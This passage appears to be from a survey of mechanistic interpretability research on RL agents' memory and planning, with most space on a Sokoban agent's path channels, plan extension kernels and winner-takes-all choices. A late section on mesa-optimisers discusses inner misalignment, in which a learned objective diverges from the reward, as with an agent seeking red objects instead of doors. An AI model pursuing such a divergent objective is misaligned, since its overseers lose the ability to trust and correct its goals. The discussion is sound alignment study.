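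Isolated attractors suit facts with a few possible values. To store a continuous quantity, a network can use a line attractor, a row of fixed points along which the memory can rest anywhere. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, found one in networks trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. In each network they located about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve. Positive words pushed the memory one way along the curve, negative words the other way, and neutral words had little effect.

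Near a fixed point, the derivative product becomes much simpler because every update has about the same matrix $J$. An input $x$ from $k$ steps ago changes the memory by

$$J^k B x = \sum_a \lambda_a^k\, r_a\,(\ell_a^\top B x),$$

where $B$ is the derivative of the update with respect to the input. For each pattern $a$, the term in brackets gives how much of the input the network writes, $\lambda_a^k$ gives how much it keeps, and $r_a$ is the direction in which it stores the result. The head can use whatever part of $r_a$ lines up with its own weights.

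In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest pattern had a time constant (the time it takes to decay to 37% of its original size) of roughly 1,000 words. The next two had time constants of about 100 words, and an average review had about 175 words. The slowest pattern lined up with the line of fixed points, which lined up with the weights of the output layer. The network was therefore mainly keeping a running count of positive and negative words.

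This explanation is good but incomplete. The linear approximation was off by about 10% after one update, and the errors accumulated over a review, so the approximation classified reviews much less accurately than the network did. On the Yelp data, the LSTM also beat a simple word-counting model, 95.1% to 93.4%. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspect the LSTM also handles phrases such as "not bad", but they did not find the mechanism. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) replaces the linear approximation with nonlinear models on low-dimensional surfaces that pass through the fixed points.

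### When the input keeps the memory moving

An agent rarely receives a constant input, so its memory may never settle near the fixed points found with the input held at zero. For example, in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks, with random noise as the only input, to produce outputs with the same statistics as those of a hidden Markov model. Such a model jumps at random between a few hidden states, each with its own probabilities for the visible output.

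Without noise, the memory of every trained network settled to a single fixed point, rather than to a separate attractor for each hidden state. With noise, it moved around a closed loop, slowly through regions that corresponded to different outputs and quickly between them. Linearising around the fixed point could not explain this motion.

Torre and colleagues found the explanation in the connections between units. In a network of 150 units trained on a two-state model, they identified six units, which they call kick neurons, in two groups of three. Each group excites itself and inhibits the other. Two larger populations, comprising about 70 units, gradually accumulate the noise, and each excites one group of kick neurons and inhibits the other. While the memory is in a slow region, the kick neurons that can move it out are off. When enough noise accumulates, they switch on and push the memory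 to the other region.

Interventions supported this account. When the researchers silenced the kick neurons, or cut off the noise that reached them through the larger populations, the memory stayed in one region. Doubling the kick neurons' activity made the memory overshoot. Similar changes to other units did not disrupt the switching. This account explains the update more fully than a map of fixed points does, because it identifies which connections cause each transition.

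### Turning a recurrent policy into a finite-state machine

If an agent's memory mostly moves among a limited number of distinct states, a diagram of those states might describe it better than equations. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) introduced a way to extract such a diagram from a trained agent as a Moore machine. A Moore machine has a finite set of states, an action for each state, and a table giving the next state for each combination of current state and observation.

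The method records the agent's hidden states and observation features, then trains two small networks to compress them into short codes and reconstruct them. In later work with the same method, every element of a code is −1, 0 or 1. The researchers insert the two compressors into the agent, so that only coded information passes from one timestep to the next, and retrain the agent if it plays worse. They then run it again and record every transition between codes. For the video game Pong, this produced a machine with 373 states. A standard algorithm merged states that were equivalent in terms of future actions, which reduced the machine to three states and kept its perfect score of 21.

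In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) argue that this last step makes the machine harder to understand. The algorithm preserves the agent's actions but ignores what the states mean. In Pong, it put frames from very different moments of play into a single state. It also hid the agent's choice between courses of action by merging the state where the agent made that choice with unrelated states.

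Danesh and colleagues therefore kept the full machine and simplified only its diagram. They replaced each unbranched sequence with a single arrow and combined parallel arrows between the same two states. This left mainly the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. A machine for Bowling with 630 states had only five decision points.

They then tested whether the decisions mattered by deleting branches one at a time and sending the agent down the most common branch instead. If the score stayed within a set tolerance, they made the deletion permanent. In all seven Atari games they studied, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score. The remaining policy was a fixed sequence of actions that ignored the screen. This worked because the games were deterministic, so the same actions always had the same results.

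At the start of each round of Pong, the agent chose between several routines based on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. One routine was enough to win every point. A saliency map would correctly have highlighted the ball, but a viewer would probably have assumed that the agent was tracking it.

Pruning can show that a decision is unnecessary for the score, but the original agent still made it. The pruned machine is a simpler policy that scores equally well, and it could behave differently from the original agent if the game changed. The machine also describes the agent after the researchers inserted the compressors, and contains only the transitions they recorded.

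The method worked less well when observations mattered more. For CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, it produced a clear machine with two decision points, based mainly on how fast the pole was tipping. For Lunar Lander, pruning only reduced the number of decision points from 195 to 184. In randomised Atari games, different episodes produced mostly different states, so there was no compact diagram. Danesh and colleagues leave open whether the method failed or such agents really store a large collection of separate routines.

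### Small circuits in DreamerV3

Another approach is to look for the smallest part of the network that can store and use memories. Sobotka (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, did this for DreamerV3, an agent that learns a recurrent model of its environment and uses the model's predictions to train its policy. The search was differentiable, so gradient descent could select the weights.

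Such methods typically multiply each weight $\theta_i$ by a mask value $m_i$ between 0 and 1. They freeze the weights and train only the mask, to minimise

$$L(m \odot \theta) + \beta \sum_i m_i,$$

where $L$ measures how badly the masked network performs and $\beta$ sets the penalty for keeping weights. During the search, the method pushes every mask value towards 0 or 1, so that each weight ends up either deleted or unchanged. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes a version of this for language models, which gradually reduces the importance of less relevant components and so can select components that work well together.

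Sobotka found circuits that retained full performance on the task with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters. The circuits appeared early in training, and Sobotka used them to modify the agent's behaviour after training, with an average success rate of 90%.

A result like this shows more than a probe does because a circuit has to produce the output, as *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) argues for speech networks. Successful edits are further evidence that the selected weights can control behaviour.

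But a small circuit that is sufficient for the task isn't yet an explanation. In a network with 10 million weights, 0.16% is 16,000 weights, and someone has to work out what they compute. There may also be several sufficient circuits. For the T-Maze agent whose head reads $m + n$, a search that penalised size would keep only one of the two units, and that circuit would describe only half of what the agent does.

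The search is also a form of training. Sobotka found that masks from these circuits could improve agents that had not finished training. A masked network can therefore do things the original could not, so its performance does not prove that the original worked the same way. Running the same search on a network with random weights would show how much of the performance the search can produce on its own. To count as an explanation, the circuit would also have to predict what the full agent does, including its mistakes.

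### Edits that must launch a whole trajectory

Editing the memory can test the update as well as the head if the researcher makes the edit once and then lets the network run. When Bush and colleagues redirected the Sokoban agent, they repeated their edits over many timesteps, so the agent did not have to carry the change forward. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang intervened on networks that simulate Atari games and changed their predictions, but a changed prediction does not necessarily last.

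The single edits that Liu and Chen made to their model of two colliding objects had to last for 12 steps. To find where to edit, they ran 1,024 pairs of simulations that were identical until one object's velocity changed in one of them. They subtracted the hidden states at that moment and found the directions that captured most of the differences. The edit was

$$h' = h + U\,c(s, r),$$

where the columns of $U$ are the chosen directions and $c$ is a simple formula that calculates how far to move along each. It needs only the objects' current positions and velocities, $s$, and the requested change in velocity, $r$. The formula therefore works without the hidden state that the edit is trying to imitate.

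One or two directions were not enough, and four was the smallest number that passed. Liu and Chen then repeated the procedure without changes on three newly trained models, requiring success in at least 80% of cases with collisions and at least 80% without. Two models passed, but the third reached only 71% without collisions. In two of the three models, an edit fitted at step 7 also worked unchanged at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9. The formula could also change both components of an object's velocity at once, although Liu and Chen had fitted it only to changes in one.

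The position edits failed because an unedited model and a randomly edited one also passed the basic accuracy test, so passing it was not evidence that the edits had any effect.

Although the velocity edits succeeded, they do not explain the update, because their effect quickly spreads beyond the four edited directions. Liu and Chen estimated that less than 3% of the effect remained along those directions after one step, so an analysis that followed only them would miss almost all of the change.

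The model also received no observations after the edit and took no actions. An agent would receive a new observation at the next timestep, and if that observation contradicted the edit, the update might overwrite the edit. Testing an agent in the same way would therefore require examining how its recurrent core combines stored information with new observations.

### Retrieval by attention

A transformer agent doesn't have to carry a fact through every update, because it can retrieve it from its record when needed. For each entry $i$ in the record, an attention head computes a key $\kappa_i$, which is used for matching, and a value $v_i$, which holds the content. It compares the keys with a query $q_t$ from the current timestep and returns a weighted average of the values:

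$$\sum_i \alpha_{ti} v_i, \qquad \alpha_{ti} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot \kappa_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q_t \cdot \kappa_j / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the number of elements in each key. An old observation can reach the present in one such operation, however many timesteps have passed, so its influence need not shrink as $0.9^k$ does. But the agent loses direct access to an entry as soon as it drops out of the record.

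*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* studies this kind of memory in a three-layer transformer called MemoryDT. The agent starts beside a ball or a key, walks down a corridor and must turn towards the matching object at the end. MemoryDT learned by imitating another agent's recorded episodes. Its input covers nine timesteps and includes observations, actions and the total reward the user wants it to obtain. If the user asks for zero reward, MemoryDT goes to the wrong object.

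In one situation, the agent had almost no preference between left and right, with a logit difference of −0.07. Changing the object in the instruction from a key to a ball moved the difference to −8.3, a strong preference for right. Activation patching at each layer and timestep revealed that information about the instruction went from the only observation that showed it to the one four timesteps later, where the agent chose its turn. It did not pass through the timesteps in between.

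This shows where the retrieval happens, but not how the query matches the right entry or how later layers combine the instruction with the positions of the two objects. The post presents the work as unfinished and reports no well-understood circuit.

MemoryDT could also recover the instruction by seeing the original object again. In one of the four possible layouts, when asked for a high reward, it did not clearly favour either turn. If it took its most probable action at each timestep, it turned right twice, bringing the object back into view, and then went to the correct target. But when asked for zero reward in the same layout, it turned towards the wrong object 88% of the time, which suggests that the instruction was already available in its record.

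## How a Sokoban agent builds a plan and turns it into moves

The analysis of MemoryDT's circuit is unfinished, but researchers have traced the computation of one recurrent agent, a DRC, most of the way from the picture of the board to the move. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the agent's planning algorithm from its weights. Taufeeque and colleagues then revised the paper for a 2026 conference under the title *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

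The agent is a DRC(3,3) with about 1.29 million weights, which Taufeeque and colleagues trained for their 2024 study. Bush and colleagues trained and probed a different network. Studies of both networks found that the agent stores its plan square by square and extends it from both ends. This suggests that the DRC design tends to produce such plans, but the mechanisms described below come from only one of the two networks.

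### The gate equations

At each tick, every layer computes four grids, $i$, $j$, $f$ and $o$, each from a sum of the same form. For gate $g$ in layer $d$ at tick $n$, the sum is

$$a_g = W_{ge} * e_t + W_{g1} * h_{d-1}^{n} + W_{g2} * h_d^{n-1} + b_g,$$

where $*$ is convolution, $e_t$ is the encoder's output, $h_{d-1}^{n}$ is the hidden state of the layer below, $h_d^{n-1}$ is the layer's own hidden state from the previous tick, and $b_g$ is a constant. For the bottom layer, the top layer's hidden state from the previous tick takes the place of $h_{d-1}^{n}$. The equation leaves out the pooled summary and a channel that marks the edge of the board. The layer then computes

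$$i = \tanh(a_i), \quad j = \sigma(a_j), \quad f = \sigma(a_f), \quad o = \tanh(a_o),$$

$$c_d^n = f \odot c_d^{n-1} + i \odot j, \qquad h_d^n = o \odot \tanh(c_d^n).$$

Here $i$ is the new material, $j$ is the input gate that scales it, $f$ is the forget gate and $o$ is the output gate. The output gate in this network lies between −1 and 1, rather than between 0 and 1 as in a standard LSTM, so it can reverse the sign of what it passes on, which matters when a path hits a wall.

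To find out which of these parts the agent needs, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced each one with its average value at the first tick of every timestep. Averaging out the cell state lowered the share of levels the agent solved by 21%, and averaging out the forget gate lowered it by under 3%. When they did the same to $i$, $j$, $o$ or the hidden state, the agent solved no levels at all. They therefore simplified the update to

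$$h_d^n \approx o \odot \tanh(\mu + i \odot j),$$

where $\mu$ is a constant. So on most levels the agent keeps its plan mainly by passing hidden states through the kernels $W_{g1}$ and $W_{g2}$, rather than in the cell state. The cell state looks very similar to the hidden state in this network, which may be why Bush and colleagues could read a plan from the cell state of theirs.

The test covered only the first of the three ticks, so it may understate what the cell state and forget gate do at the other two. The forget gate does have one important role, helping to collect the agent's next move.

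### Path channels

The hidden states of the three layers have 96 channels in total, and each channel is a grid that matches the board. The researchers inspected all the channels by eye and sorted them into seven groups.

| Group | Channels | What the channel marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares that a box will leave in one particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares that the agent will leave in one particular direction |
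| Combined path | 29 | Squares on a path, with several directions mixed together |
| Grid next action | 4 | The agent's next move, at the agent's own square |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The agent's next move, copied to every square |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unknown |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Some mark a square with a strongly negative activation instead of a positive one, and many store their pattern a square or two away from its true place. The researchers corrected for this shift before labelling the channels.

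The gates of a DRC multiply channel by channel, so single channels are more likely to be the right unit of analysis than single units are in a linear core. Taufeeque and colleagues found direct evidence for this in 2024. They trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden state to re-express its activations as a few active features at a time. Every interpretable feature they found was already present in a single channel, and the channels predicted the agent's next move slightly better than the autoencoder features did.

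The labels also passed a statistical check, in which the researchers predicted each channel's activations from the objects on the board and the moves that the agent and boxes would later make. For the box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 66% with the true activations, compared with 21% using the objects alone. These channels therefore contain mostly information about the future, which the agent has to compute.

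A single set of arrows could not represent every plan, because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. The network therefore uses short-term channels for roughly the next ten timesteps and long-term channels for moves about 10 to 50 timesteps ahead. To measure how well a channel predicts a move, the researchers calculated the probability that it is more active on a square where the move will happen than on one where it will not. This probability was above 95% for the short-term box channels over the next ten timesteps, and the long-term channels came close to that for later moves.

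### Starting and extending a path

The encoder has two convolutional layers with no nonlinearity between or after them. This let the researchers multiply its weights into those of the gates, producing a single filter, 9 by 9 squares in size, from the picture to each gate. In the filters for the box-movement channels, a box activates squares ahead of it in the channel's direction, and a target activates squares on the side from which a box would arrive. For example, a box-right channel starts a path segment running right from each box and another running left from each target.

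In the one-box level, where the box is on square 3 and the target on square 5, the encoder's filters can activate the box-right channel on both squares of the box's path at once. When the box and target are further apart or not aligned, the two pieces of path do not meet, and the recurrent core has to connect them.

It does this with the 3 by 3 kernels that link path channels to one another, which the paper calls plan extension kernels. A simplified equation shows how they work. Let $r_x$ be the activation of a box-right channel at square $x$ of a row, counting from the left. Ignoring the separate gates, one update is roughly

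$$r'_x = \phi(k_0 r_x + k_f r_{x-1} + k_b r_{x+1} + s_x),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the nonlinearities and $s_x$ for all other inputs, such as the encoder's. The weight $k_0$ preserves what is already there. The weight $k_f$ extends a path forward: a box that someone pushes right from square $x-1$ arrives at $x$, and could continue right from there. The weight $k_b$ extends a path backward: if the plan needs a box to leave square $x+1$ to the right, that box could have come from $x$.

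Other kernels let the path turn by connecting channels for different directions, so that a path running right can continue down. Their weights are smaller than those of the straight kernels, and the path usually goes straight until something stops it.

Together these kernels encode the basic Sokoban rule that a pushed box moves to the next square in the same direction. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore compare them to the transition model of a conventional planning program, which predicts what each action will do. But the comparison rests on kernels averaged over many pairs of channels. When the researchers plotted the individual kernels between box-down channels, many had the ideal pattern but most did not. The rule describes the combined effect of the kernels, and the network does not store it in any single place in its weights.

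Each 3 by 3 kernel can move information only one square at a time. Several channels for the same direction in different layers speed this up by letting a path grow by a square at each layer. On a 20 by 20 board, the paths had grown 7 to 10 squares from both ends within the first four timesteps.

Memory lets each timestep continue from where the previous one stopped. This may explain a finding in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), which trained DRC-based agents to play Sokoban. Agents with memory did best with two to four layers, while agents without memory kept improving with more layers.

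### Obstacles and dead ends

Negative inputs stop the extension kernels from carrying a path too far. Without them, in the one-box level, the forward kernel would spread activity from square 4 onto the target, and the backward kernel would spread it from square 3 to square 2. These inputs come from the encoder and from the entity channels that mark targets, and they make $s_x$ negative in the equation above. Walls stop a path in the same way.

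The kernels also pass on negative activations, which lets the network abandon a path it has already built. In one demonstration, on a 20 by 20 level, the path from the target reached a junction where one branch continued straight up and the other turned left. The straight kernels are stronger, so the path went up, met a wall, turned, and ran into a second wall.

At the second wall, a box-right channel's output gate was strongly negative, which made the activation there negative too. The extension kernels carried this negative activation back along the path and weakened the upward branch at the junction. The left branch then became active and eventually met the path coming from the box.

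To test this explanation, the researchers made the activations near the second wall positive. The network no longer abandoned the dead end, and its plan ran through the wall. They then searched 512 levels for similar cases, where a square on a path lost more than half its activation in one step just after a neighbouring square's activation had turned negative. Making the neighbour's activation positive prevented the loss in 85% of cases in the long-term channels but only 49% in the short-term ones.

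The lower figure is not surprising, because short-term channels also become negative when directions compete. The researchers chose these cases for their resemblance to backtracking, so the percentages do not measure how many levels the agent could solve without backtracking.

### Choosing between two equally good paths

Suppose a box has to go down and to the right to reach its target, and the floor between them is open. Pushing it down and then right takes the same number of moves as right and then down. Taufeeque and colleagues followed the network tick by tick on a level like this.

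By the second tick of the first timestep, both paths were visible in the box-movement channels. The box-down and box-right channels had similar activations at the box's own square, so the plan did not yet determine the first push. Over the next two timesteps, the extension kernels kept lengthening both paths. By the last tick of the second timestep, the box-down channel was more active than the box-right channel at the box's square, and the right-then-down path faded soon after.

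The choice comes from kernels that link the short-term channels at the same square. Each direction strengthens itself and inhibits the others, an arrangement known as winner-takes-all. With $d$ for the activation of box-down and $r$ for box-right, a simplified version is

$$d' = s_d\, d - k r, \qquad r' = s_r\, r - k d.$$

If $s_d$ and $s_r$ both equal $s$, subtracting one equation from the other gives $d' - r' = (s + k)(d - r)$. A small lead therefore grows whenever $s + k$ is greater than 1, but an exact tie would last forever. The trained network can break ties because box-down strengthens itself slightly more than box-right does.

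For example, suppose $s_d = 1.1$, $s_r = 1$ and $k = 0.3$, and both activations start at 1. These numbers are invented, but the researchers saw the same pattern.

| Updates | Box-down | Box-right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.62 | −0.10 |

Both activations fall at first. Once box-right is weak, it can no longer suppress box-down, and box-down recovers. When the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, neither direction could suppress the other, and both paths stayed active.

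In normal play, the shorter path usually wins this competition because it connects first, not because the network compares path lengths. In another experiment, the researchers started the network with two half-built paths in its hidden state, with full lengths of 13 and 7 squares. Both were two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer path, which arrived with a higher activation because of the straight kernels. When the researchers left the longer path three squares short, the network chose the shorter one.

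The agent sometimes moves before the competition is settled. In a level from the 2024 study, the agent could reach a box by two equally good routes. It went right for three steps, returned to the start and then went left. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the plan to favour one route, the agent took that route directly.

The winner-takes-all pattern appears early in training. In saved copies of the network, the researchers measured the average weight from each direction to itself and to the other directions. For about the first 10 million timesteps, both were close to zero. By 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training, each direction was strengthening itself and inhibiting the others. The weights grew after that, but the pattern stayed the same.

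### From path to move

Once a box has a path, the agent still needs to work out where to walk. While it pushes, the agent is always one square behind the box, so its path is the box's path shifted back by one square. In the one-box level, agent-right should be active on squares 2 and 3. The researchers found a kernel that makes this shift for downward pushes by copying a box-down channel into an agent-down channel one square higher.

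The agent-movement channels have their own extension kernels, which find a route from the agent to the place where it has to start pushing. In the one-box level, this route supplies the first four moves. The agent's path now includes every move of the solution, and the network has to pick the next one.

The four grid next-action channels, one for each direction, represent the agent's next move. Their gates receive activity from the agent-movement channels, and some gates subtract box movements from agent movements so that only the agent's own square stands out. A signal that marks the agent's position at the first tick adds to the activity on that square. Each agent-movement channel also inhibits the next-action channels for the other three directions. At the agent's square, the forget gate then lets the chosen direction build up in the cell state. In the one-box level, the next-action channel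 for "up" should become active on square 4.

The network then takes the maximum of each of these channels over the whole board and copies it to every square of a matching pooled channel. The output network converts the pooled channels into action probabilities. It does not need the agent's location, because the move is now encoded on every square.

The output network contains about 0.8 million weights, well over half of the agent's total, but most moves can be chosen with far fewer. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the output network with a probe of 135 weights that read the top layer's hidden state. On medium-difficulty levels, the probe chose the same action as the original network 77.9% of the time.

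### Updating the plan after a move

After the agent moves, the plan still contains that move until the next observation removes it. The encoder's filters for the path channels respond to the agent and boxes with the opposite sign to the plan, so their new positions cancel the arrows they have just followed. The stopping signals also start from the new positions, which keeps the extension kernels from growing the path back.

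Erasing a move also lets a later one enter the short-term plan. Suppose the agent plans to push one box right across a square, then another box down across the same square. A long-term channel holds the downward push from early on and constantly sends activity to the short-term box-down channel through the output gate. But until the first push happens, the short-term box-right channel keeps the box-down channel's $j$ gate close to zero. This keeps the product $i \odot j$ close to zero, so the downward push cannot enter the short-term plan.

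The later downward push remains in the long-term channels because they do not take part in the winner-takes-all competition. Once the first box has moved right, the observation erases the box-right arrow and the inhibition disappears. The $j$ gate then opens, and the downward push moves into the short-term channel, where it can influence the agent's next moves.

### How well the account predicts the agent's behaviour

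If the path channels store the plan, removing their memory should do much more damage than removing the other channels' memory. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the stored contents of a group of channels at each timestep with values recomputed from the previous observation alone.

| Channels without long-term memory | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
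| All 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The random selection serves as a control because the first group has more channels than the last. With equal numbers of channels, losing path memory still did about four times as much damage. The intact agent solves 76.6% of these medium-difficulty levels, so a fall of 57.6% would leave it solving about 32%. Either many of the levels it still solves don't need a plan that lasts from one timestep to the next, or the network can rebuild what it needs from the board. The fall of 10.5% means that the other channels also store something useful.

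The researchers also edited the channels on 10,000 timesteps to change which action the agent took. They compared the results with those of the probes from their 2024 study.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

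Editing the next-action channels was expected to work because they are the last step before the output network. The results for the movement channels are more informative because those channels come earlier in the computation. The agent-movement channels scored 53.2%, partly because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the researchers included timesteps when it was.

Editing the channels clearly worked better than editing along the probe's direction for the agent's moves, but for the boxes the difference is within the margins of error. The figures are generous because an edit counts as successful if any of the alternative directions worked. When Taufeeque and colleagues averaged over the alternatives instead, the probes' success rates were only 49.3% for boxes and 7.1% for the agent. The table therefore shows that the channels can control the agent's actions, but not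 that any particular redirection will usually succeed.

Predicting how to fix a failure is a stronger test of an explanation. The agent's output network accepts only boards of 10 by 10 squares, but replacing it with the 135-weight probe lets the agent play on larger ones. The agent then solved simple zig-zag levels only up to 15 by 15 squares. It solved the backtracking level at 20 by 20 squares but not at 30 by 30.

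Activations in the path channels fade as a path grows, and beyond 10 to 15 squares they become too weak to extend it. For example, if each square passed on 85% of its activation to the next, only 9% would be left after 15 squares. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 would raise that 85% to 102%, and the signal would no longer fade.

Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied $W_{g1}$ and $W_{g2}$ by a constant in this way. The agent then solved zig-zag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares and the backtracking level at 40 by 40. The main text gives the factor as 1.4, but the appendix reports these successes with 1.2. According to the appendix, with a factor of 1.4 the plan for the 40 by 40 level got stuck in a loop, while activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically.

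This is good evidence that fading paths caused the failures. It is weaker evidence that the path channels contain the whole mechanism, because scaling only their kernels worked less well than scaling all the kernels in $W_{g1}$ and $W_{g2}$.

All of these tests used one trained network. For a partial replication, the researchers trained four more with different random seeds and automatically labelled their channels according to how well each one predicted future moves. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels, and most had the winner-takes-all pattern. The automatic labels are approximate, matching the hand-made labels for the original network's box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7%. The researchers compared the networks using labels and averaged kernels, but did not repeat the edits and ablations that show what these parts do.

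### What the account leaves unexplained

Twenty-one of the 96 channels have no label. The paper's main text describes them as heuristics that are sometimes important, apparently on harder levels, but its appendix describes them as not very useful. The memory ablation does not show which description is right, because it removed the memory of these channels together with that of the entity and next-action channels.

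It is also unclear how the network decides which box to push first. The agent sometimes pushes one box partway, works on another, and then returns to the first, which saves walking. The path channels contain the routes for both boxes, but nobody has found what makes the agent switch. Bush and colleagues left the same question open when they found a spatial plan with little information about timing.

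How a path grows is not fully explained either. Paths tend to grow towards boxes and targets within about 10 to 15 squares, instead of spreading in every direction as one would expect from the kernels described above. Small changes to the level, such as moving the agent one square, can also change which plan the agent chooses, even when the best plan stays the same.

The agent also has some mechanism for avoiding pushes that would make the level unsolvable. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that their edits seemed to redirect a box only when the new direction would not obviously trap it. For example, the agent would not push a box against a wall if the rest of the plan required the box to be away from the wall. Negative activations in the short-term channels seem to contribute, but the researchers have not traced how the network detects that a push would trap a box.

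The protection failed in one level, where the agent put a box on a target, pushed it off to make room for a second box, and repeated this endlessly, although another target was free. The 2025 analysis found that the network treats each box separately, without a single representation of the whole board. That is consistent with the mistake, since each box could have a good path to the same target, but it does not explain why the agent usually avoids such conflicts.

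The value head may estimate the remaining reward by counting the active squares in the network's path channels, but this is a conjecture. The agent loses 0.1 reward at each timestep, so the remaining reward depends largely on how many moves are left. In the 2024 study, a linear probe given only each channel's average activation explained 95% to 99.5% of the variation in the value estimate, which is some evidence for the conjecture. But the researchers have not traced the calculation through the weights. One channel also has a single square that seems to track either the value or the time elapsed, so counting squares may be only part of the explanation.

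Working out the mechanisms took much more effort than finding the plan. Du and Chung (2026) illustrate the difference in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, where they gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and the research question of Bush and colleagues, but not the answers. On average, the team rediscovered 75.8% of the original findings. The agents were good at finding what the network represents, but they missed that plans grow from both ends and struggled to explain how the network computes them.

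### Is the agent a mesa-optimiser?

Taufeeque and colleagues also claim that their agent is a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that is itself an optimiser. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly.

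The definition depends on how a system works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer searched for a way to do that. Similarly, an agent could solve Sokoban levels by following rules that training had selected, without optimising anything itself.

The distinction matters because a learned objective can differ from the reward. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek red objects instead, and no one would notice until it encountered a blue door. If an agent has an explicit objective, researchers could in principle find and check it before that happens.

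*Pacing Outside the Box*, a post from the research organisation FAR.AI, presented the Sokoban network as a mesa-optimiser before anyone had traced its mechanism in the weights. The group had also studied a simpler candidate, a recurrent network that solves mazes by filling in dead ends until only the correct path is left. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes that network as technically a learned optimiser, but of little use for studying more capable optimisers because its range of possible goals is so narrow.

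The Sokoban agent arguably plans, because it builds several candidate paths at once, weakens those that lead to dead ends and keeps the strongest. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations of the path channels to a value function, which a planning program uses to score its options and choose between them. They are more cautious in their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, where they write "sort of a value function" but still call the agent a concrete example of a mesa-optimiser.

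One objection comes from the group's own earlier work. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They could not find a value for each plan in the activations. The levels where the network needed more thinking time also did not match those where A*, a standard search algorithm, needed more work.

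The later analysis suggests why they found no such values. Directions compete at a single square, so the network does not need to score each complete plan. This is still a kind of search, since the network creates alternatives and information about where they lead affects which one it keeps. But it is more local than the search in a typical planning program, which compares whole plans by their predicted outcomes.

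The claim that the agent has an explicit objective is harder to defend. The activation that marks a square as part of a path also determines whether the path survives, so there is no separate score. The activation's strength depends on how the path grew as well as where it leads, which is why the network could choose a 13-square path over a 7-square one. Taufeeque and colleagues interpret this as a harmless difference between the agent's learned values and its reward, which penalises every extra timestep. The network may instead have no objective about path length, only a way of growing paths that usually produces short ones.

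The value head doesn't resolve the question, because it has no influence on the agent's choice of action.

The evidence therefore supports calling the agent a planner that searches for routes, but not yet a mesa-optimiser in the full sense. A useful next experiment would be to edit the entity channels to mark an ordinary floor square as a target. If the agent then planned a route to that square, avoided dead ends on the way and pushed a box onto it, that would show the network represents its goal separately from the machinery for pursuing it.

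## How the agent's actions shape its later inputs

An agent's actions also affect its later computation by changing what it observes. For example, the Sokoban agent's new position erases the last move from its plan. This effect occurs outside the network, so researchers can study it only by letting the agent act.

### A change that travels by two routes

Consider an agent whose hidden state and observation are each a single number:

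$$h_{t+1} = 0.5h_t + x_{t+1}, \qquad a_t = -0.4h_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + a_t.$$

The observation $x$ is the agent's position on a line, and the action $a$ moves it. At each update, the memory keeps half of its old value and adds the new position. If everything starts at zero, the agent never moves.

Suppose a researcher adds 1 to $h_0$. In open-loop replay, the researcher feeds the network the observations from the original run, which are all zero. The edit then halves at each timestep, so $h_1$ is 0.5. In a closed-loop run, the edited memory also produces an action of −0.4, which moves the agent to −0.4, so $h_1$ is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.

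The 0.5 comes through the hidden state and the −0.4 through the changed world. We can measure the −0.4 separately by recording the observations from the edited closed-loop run and feeding them to an unedited copy of the network.

| Timestep | Effect through the hidden state | Effect through the world | Closed-loop total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | −0.400 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.250 | −0.640 | −0.390 |
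| 3 | 0.125 | −0.604 | −0.479 |

In the closed loop, the edit's effect changes sign, and by the third timestep it is almost four times as large as in replay. Someone who used only replay would conclude that the effect fades.

Replay isolates the recurrent core and shows how the network processes a change when its inputs stay the same. The derivative product in the section on memory is also an open-loop measure, because it holds the other observations fixed. A closed-loop run shows how the change affects what the agent does, including the environment's response, but it doesn't separate the two routes.

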